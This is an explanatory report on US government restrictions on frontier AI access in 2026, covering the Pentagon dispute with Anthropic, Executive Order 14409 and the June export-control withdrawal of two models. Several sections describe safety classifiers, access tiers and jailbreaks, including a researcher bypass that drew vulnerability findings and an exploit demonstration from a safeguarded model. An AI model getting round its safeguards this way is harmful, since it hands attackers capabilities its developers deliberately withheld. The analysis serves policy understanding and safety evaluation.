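# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models in 2026

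## What access to a frontier model is and how it can be withdrawn

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Until 2026, the companies that built them decided when to release them, to whom and on what terms, and usually released them to anyone willing to pay. In 2026, the United States government began to take part in those decisions by making requests, issuing orders and refusing to buy.

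The Center for American Progress, a think tank that leans towards the Democrats, defines a frontier model in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as one that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. The think tank calls this a moving benchmark, since a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building such models.

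The US government uses a narrower category. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, President Trump told the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified and concerns only cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A model could therefore be outstanding at chemistry and fall outside the category. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the meaning to the classified process. An obvious public alternative is a threshold in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, published an objection to relying on compute alone: developers can arrange their training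 to stay under the threshold, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model does without crossing it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model consists of its weights, an enormous set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers without ever holding a copy. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is hosted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, subscribers use it through the company's own services, and developers use it through Anthropic's platform or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

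Each request from a developer's software carries an API key, a string of characters tied to an account, and access depends on that account's entry in a list. When OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for security work, approved keys reached the model while ordinary keys got a "not found" error, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders in Limited Preview*. A provider can change this list within minutes for one user, a country or everyone. Anthropic received the government's order of 12 June 2026 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

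A provider cannot easily restrict access by nationality. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but some of them work in the offices of American customers, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply immediately only by switching the models off for Americans too.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Nobody can recall such a model once it is published. The developer can take down the download page and a government can forbid companies on its territory to host the model, but copies on other people's machines keep working. Safeguards are also hard to maintain, because the download does not include the checks that a provider runs around a hosted model, and a competent user can train away many of the refusals that the developer trained in. A state that wants to restrict an open-weight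 model therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

### Tiers, classifiers and jailbreaks

Providers of hosted models can also give different users different versions of the same model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model" in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and it charges the same price for both. Fable is open to paying subscribers and developers. If its safeguards flag a question about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes.

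Anthropic's own test results show that Fable and Mythos differ little apart from their safeguards, so a customer admitted to Mythos gets the same intelligence with fewer blocks. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards are triggered. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic reports a score of 89.6 per cent for Mythos and none for Fable. The access tiers do not exactly match model names, because Anthropic can also unlock advanced cyber capabilities on some of its cheaper models for verified security teams.

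The boundary between such tiers consists mostly of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. As a result, users get more refusals and downgraded answers. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the company made the margin larger than in any earlier release, and it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's system can also pause an answer if a classifier detects a likely violation while the model is still writing, and resume only after a larger model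 has reviewed the conversation.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that bypasses these safeguards. Some jailbreaks yield only harmless answers that the safeguards block as a safety margin. Among harmful jailbreaks, a narrow one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Before the June launch, outside testers in its bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

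There is no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, so companies and governments can disagree about whether the same finding calls for a patch or a recall. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. These criteria seem sensible, but Anthropic has a stake in the result. If its account of the facts is right, a scale that gives low scores when weaker models can do the same things would have given a low score to the jailbreak behind the June order.

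### Four ways of restricting access

The oldest way to restrict access is for a company to limit its own release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company alone decides who gets access, and it excludes everyone else, at home and abroad. An excluded organisation can ask again or go to a competitor, but it has no legal right of appeal, since private sellers are mostly free to choose their customers. Sellers also have a strong commercial reason to widen access. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that a public version followed less than three months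 after the limited release.

A government can also ask a developer to limit a model's release. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, meaning organisations that get a model before the public does. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation.

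OpenAI was still choosing its own customers if it only shared the list with officials, but officials held a veto if they approved the names. When CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to dictate who gets the newest models, a White House official denied giving approvals for releases. In either case, all customers not on the list were shut out, including Americans.

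Nobody can appeal against a request, because there is no formal decision to contest. Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework for such arrangements and disclaims any mandatory licence. It creates no right enforceable in court, so a company or customer would have to sue under some other law. OpenAI complied with a request but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

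The third way is an order under export-control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department makes these decisions. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". This helps to explain why the June directive covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* shows that the directive did not itself demand a general shutdown, though it resulted in one. A company can appeal inside the department, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. Anthropic also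 complained that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern, an omission that makes the order harder to challenge. It is disputed whether this body of law applies to a hosted model, since the weights never leave the provider's computers.

A government shuts out the fewest users when it bars only its own agencies or contractors from using a supplier, and this method also offers the most recourse. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump first ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains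 that the designation applies to the military and to defence contractors in their Pentagon work. Other users could still use Claude.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, describes the results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

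The Washington judges split over whether a supplier has to intend harm. The statute describes a supply chain risk in terms of sabotage, planted functions and manipulation that could deny or disrupt a system's operation. The majority found that a supplier's actions are enough, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at hostile and deceptive acts. CCIA sides with Henderson and worries that openly agreed licence terms could now count as a security risk, which would expose many more vendors to such a bar. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

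### Ordinary products, strategic assets and strategic infrastructure

Whether any of these restrictions makes sense depends partly on what kind of thing a frontier model is. Governments can leave an ordinary product, such as a word processor, to buyers and sellers. A state loses nothing when a rival's civil servants use the same word processor, and if its maker withdrew it, users would complain and switch to another.

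A cryptanalytic tool, which breaks codes, is a strategic asset, meaning something a state tries to secure for itself or deny to rivals because it affects national power. Much of its value depends on others not having it. A rival with a copy can read the state's own messages, and a rival that learns the tool exists may change its codes.

A power grid is strategic infrastructure, which means that so many other activities depend on it that a state guards its supply. Hospitals, waterworks and banks fail within days if the electricity stops. Secrecy and exclusivity do not matter for a grid, because a country is no weaker when its neighbour also has electricity.

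A frontier model can resemble all three, depending on who is using it and for what, and the last two call for opposite policies. A state that wants to deny a model to rivals will limit who can use it, while one that treats it as infrastructure will want many users and reliable service. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that Order 14409 frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", and the order includes policies of both kinds. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models where appropriate. He also asked for a framework under which the government would get access to such models up to 30 days before other trusted partners and help choose those partners.

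How easily access can be withdrawn also depends on how the developer releases the model. Once the weights are public, a state can no longer deny the model to anyone, so countries that rely on it don't risk being cut off. Access to a hosted model is easy to withdraw, which makes the model risky infrastructure for any country that has no say over the host.

Between February and the end of June 2026, the US government moved from a contract dispute with Anthropic to an order that made two of the company's models unavailable to everyone for eighteen days. It also had OpenAI hold back a release. In early August it reportedly completed a review framework for new models but declined to make it public, as the Center for American Progress notes. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In late November, Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's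 ban was still before the courts.

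## How the restrictions began: the Pentagon dispute, Claude Mythos and the June executive order

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic when their dispute began over contract terms. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records these facts as undisputed.

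### What each side wanted

Anthropic already had a looser usage policy for military users than for the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but the policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

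Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules, which would make "lawful" a weak test. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but it would strengthen the one about surveillance.

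Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, according to the District Court. But he objected to a supplier having any say, and told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any approval role beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, though, the Pentagon had a real problem, because commanders would have had to call a supplier during an operation. Anthropic could reply that the call only added an option, because the contract otherwise prohibited that use.

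Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

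### The ban and its legal basis

In a post on the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this statement would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

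The law behind the designation allows much less. Hegseth's formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, cited section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, in commanding troops or in weapons. He must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The section gives him no power over what other agencies buy or over contractors' unrelated business.

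He also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends any challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In practice, the Pentagon ended its own contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

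Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had also cut off Claude or told staff to stop using it. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but the government offered the District Court nothing to rebut the estimate.

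Michael set out the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and said the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found it difficult to reconcile that email with the memorandum's warning.

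### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company argued its case mattered to every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI in wartime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that Judge Henderson was one of the three judges behind that order. Her later dissent is therefore hard to dismiss as a general unwillingness to defer to the military.

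In their final rulings, the courts disagreed first about the Pentagon's motive. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, and that nobody called them a security risk until the dispute became public. She concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, whereas Lin held that the government owed it a hearing before acting.

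They also stressed different facts about the technology. Anthropic told Lin that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the military, or see the military's prompts. The government did not rebut this. The Washington majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both accounts can be true, since a supplier that cannot control a model after delivery can still build restrictions into it beforehand.

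Government lawyers ended up arguing that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future model whatever the contract said. Lin replied that the Pentagon runs the same risk with any AI model whose workings it cannot inspect, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before use. Testing helps but can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so the worry has some basis. However, it is no stronger for Anthropic than for other developers unless the company's public criticism counts as evidence that it would cheat.

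The split comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The list in the 2018 law ends with "otherwise manipulate", and CCIA explains that the majority took this to mean no more than skilful control. A supplier that openly limits its own product could therefore fall under the 2018 law but not Section 3252.

Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when the maker of a critical system keeps control over some of its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason for stopping the State Department from using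 Claude.

Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling therefore protects Anthropic from the wider measures, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon and its contractors' military work. On 13 October, the company asked the full Washington court for a rehearing. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse assessed the company's chances.

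### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, the day before the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as one of a new group of models from Anthropic and OpenAI that do this better than most human specialists. In a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. The result is striking because the owners of such systems have more reason than most to look for flaws themselves. However, the speed does not show how serious the flaws were or whether an older model would have found them too.

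Defenders and attackers can both use the discovery of a software flaw, but defenders usually need longer. They have to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. This explains why Anthropic, which still lacked adequate safeguards, gave defenders access first through Project Glasswing. The head start helps only if they fix the flaws before others get a similar model.

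According to the District Court, Anthropic briefed senior US officials in several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on the model. According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it. Stanciuc reports that the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, tested it for cyber defence and digital espionage.

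The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was trying out Anthropic's newest model while the department's lawyers defended the ban on the company. Lin treated the talks about Mythos as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Officials could have feared sabotage and still tested the model, because an agency can test a model on its own terms without depending on it in battle, and an agency that distrusts a supplier has more reason to learn what its model can do. But the government gave the court no evidence for this or any other explanation. Most of what the court knew about these contacts came from Anthropic's own declaration and news reports.

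Outside the United States, only a few governments, including Britain's, could evaluate Mythos at first. European Union institutions could not, and they openly demanded access. A government that can't evaluate the model early has to rely on what Anthropic or a better-placed ally chooses to tell it about what attackers may soon be able to do. Its banks and utilities may also wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their systems.

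### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It does not name Mythos, but the Center for American Progress says the model's hacking abilities triggered it. Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks, hiring specialists and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Four provisions deal with the problems Mythos raised.

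Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. The text in the Federal Register makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating and "deconflicting" the search for flaws, confirming those found, and setting priorities for patches. Without coordination, fifty organisations using similar models to search the same widely used program would find many of the same flaws, and its few maintainers would receive fifty overlapping reports, some of them wrong.

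The clearinghouse's central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the Treasury did not specifically ask for clearinghouse funding in its 2027 budget request.

Under section 3(a), officials had 60 days to develop the classified test of cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before designating a model, the NSA director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet on the order, describes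 the test as one "against which industry may assess their models", but under the order the NSA director, not the companies, makes the determination.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two sides choose the trusted partners together. The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property in the meantime.

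The 30 days end when the company releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model can remain limited to partners, and it has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find or want a partner that the company rejects. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos first and given government partners access later. Under the framework, the government would get access first and help decide who gets it next.

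Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after release, the Congressional Research Service notes. The order moved the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and left the institute in a consulting role. It also added the joint choice of partners, which matters commercially because a company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors do can find and fix its own flaws first.

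The order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service counts as a possible gap because a major developer could stay out. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only how officials may read section 3, and doesn't forbid them to use powers they hold under other laws. The White House fact sheet leaves out the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader than it is. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models.

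## The eighteen days in June when two Anthropic models were withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, an upgraded successor to Mythos Preview. Fable was for paying customers, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It also decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change it admitted had real drawbacks with customers.

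US officials knew the release was coming and had reviewed the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company notified the government several times and nobody objected. Several people told Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had made clear they would treat the launch as the first test case for Executive Order 14409. But Trump had signed the order only a week earlier, and its classified test was not due until August, so Anthropic had no agreed standard to meet.

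### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

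Other accounts differ on how this came about. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems. At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

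The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). On Friday morning Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met other officials to decide what to do.

The two sides give different accounts of the rest of Friday. A senior White House official said the administration spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort. People close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. Amodei argued on three calls that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk of a broad jailbreak. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw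 Fable. The White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

The timing fits parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have run out at 2:30, and the formal letter arrived at 5:21, so officials waited almost three hours past their own deadline. Anthropic already knew about the finding from Amazon, but its leaders had only an afternoon to decide whether to recall a product, without any written account of what the government feared.

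Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) shows that he required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world and "until further notice". He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why he was imposing the restriction.

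The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What customers lost

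Developers' automated work froze mid-task, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had promoted Fable with an example from the payments company Stripe, whose engineers would have needed over two months to overhaul 50 million lines of code themselves. In early testing, Fable finished the work within a day. A company halfway through such a project would have had to finish it with a weaker model or wait.

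Some businesses may have been using Fable without choosing it, because their software automatically adopted the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to search their internal tools and customer systems for anything that could call either model, and to check any replacement against their contracts, data policies and industry rules before switching.

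Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, but they had it for less than four days before the withdrawal. When it returned, they could use up to half their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July; after that, they had to buy credits. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable. Project Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5.

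The withdrawal would probably have done much more damage if it had come a year after the launch. Few firms could have come to depend heavily on a product in four days, and Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout.

### The government's reasons

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Their main worry was technical. According to WIRED, the administration believed that users could disable some of Fable's guardrails and reach the stronger hacking capabilities of Mythos. Administration officials went further with Fox Business, saying that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, the particular flaws Amazon's researchers had found mattered less than what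 else users might reach in the same way.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. They spoke of "recklessness" and a "lack of seriousness", and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, wrote that Amodei had refused to do either. People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything.

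The officials' complaint has some force, because Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if users can easily get past those safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of risk that would prompt government intervention with other technologies. But Anthropic's attitude has no bearing on how much the bypass unlocked, and is at most a reason to give the company's assurances less weight.

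Some of the distrust began before Fable's release. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications company quickly when officials asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The NSA was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

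This earlier worry would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable is no obvious reason to withdraw a model that only selected organisations could use and that had fewer safeguards to bypass. The worry would also explain the focus on foreigners, which a jailbreak doesn't obviously explain because Americans can use one too. But there are simpler explanations for both. The two products share one underlying model, and export-control law applies only to foreign destinations and foreign persons.

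The news outlet Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. According to Nolan, Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Press accounts of the decision name the NSA instead. Kessler also said that no other departments had formally reviewed the order, because the type of letter Lutnick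 used doesn't require it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, doubted that security was the real motive. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he said the administration had been openly hostile toward Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The NSA's advice is some evidence for his denial, but the public can't judge how good that advice was.

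### How much the bypass unlocked

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the order, Anthropic called the flaws it had seen minor and previously known. It then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

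Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic gave her the research. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. She and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

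The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers extracted was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else they could have extracted. Anthropic is right that the finding was trivial if the technique worked only on easy tasks. If it also worked on tasks that only Mythos can do, the finding could be serious even though the researchers stopped at easy ones. The obvious test is to try the technique on a hard task. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account describes no such test. Officials who told reporters about the NSA's review did not say what the agency had tried either.

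Anthropic's explanation relies on its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. In July Anthropic published the four categories behind this policy. It prohibits some uses outright, such as making ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits, because it cannot yet tell professionals from criminals. It allows many requests for "low-risk dual use", which includes finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks a large share. It tries to allow the fourth category, benign work such as debugging.

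The margin consists mostly of blocked requests from the low-risk group, along with some benign ones. It works as a buffer because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches something harmless before anything harmful. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only this buffer.

The exploit demonstration doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so one of the outputs seems to have come from beyond the margin. Anthropic could fairly reply that an exploit for a minor flaw is harmless if Haiku can write it too, but the classifiers still let through a kind of request they are supposed to stop.

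Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable wrongly flag more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase and said it would refine the classifier to reduce it.

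When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's own tests show that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. If the company is right about the technique, the new classifier barely hinders attackers and mainly inconveniences programmers. If the government is right, the classifier closes one route to much stronger capabilities, but the 99 per cent figure is only mildly reassuring because it covers only the technique in Amazon's report and attackers will try others.

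According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has made this assessment public. The Center for AI Safety notes that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the assessment is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards that officials had found inadequate on 12 June. It doesn't prove the officials wrong, though, since even very strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

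### Scoring the finding

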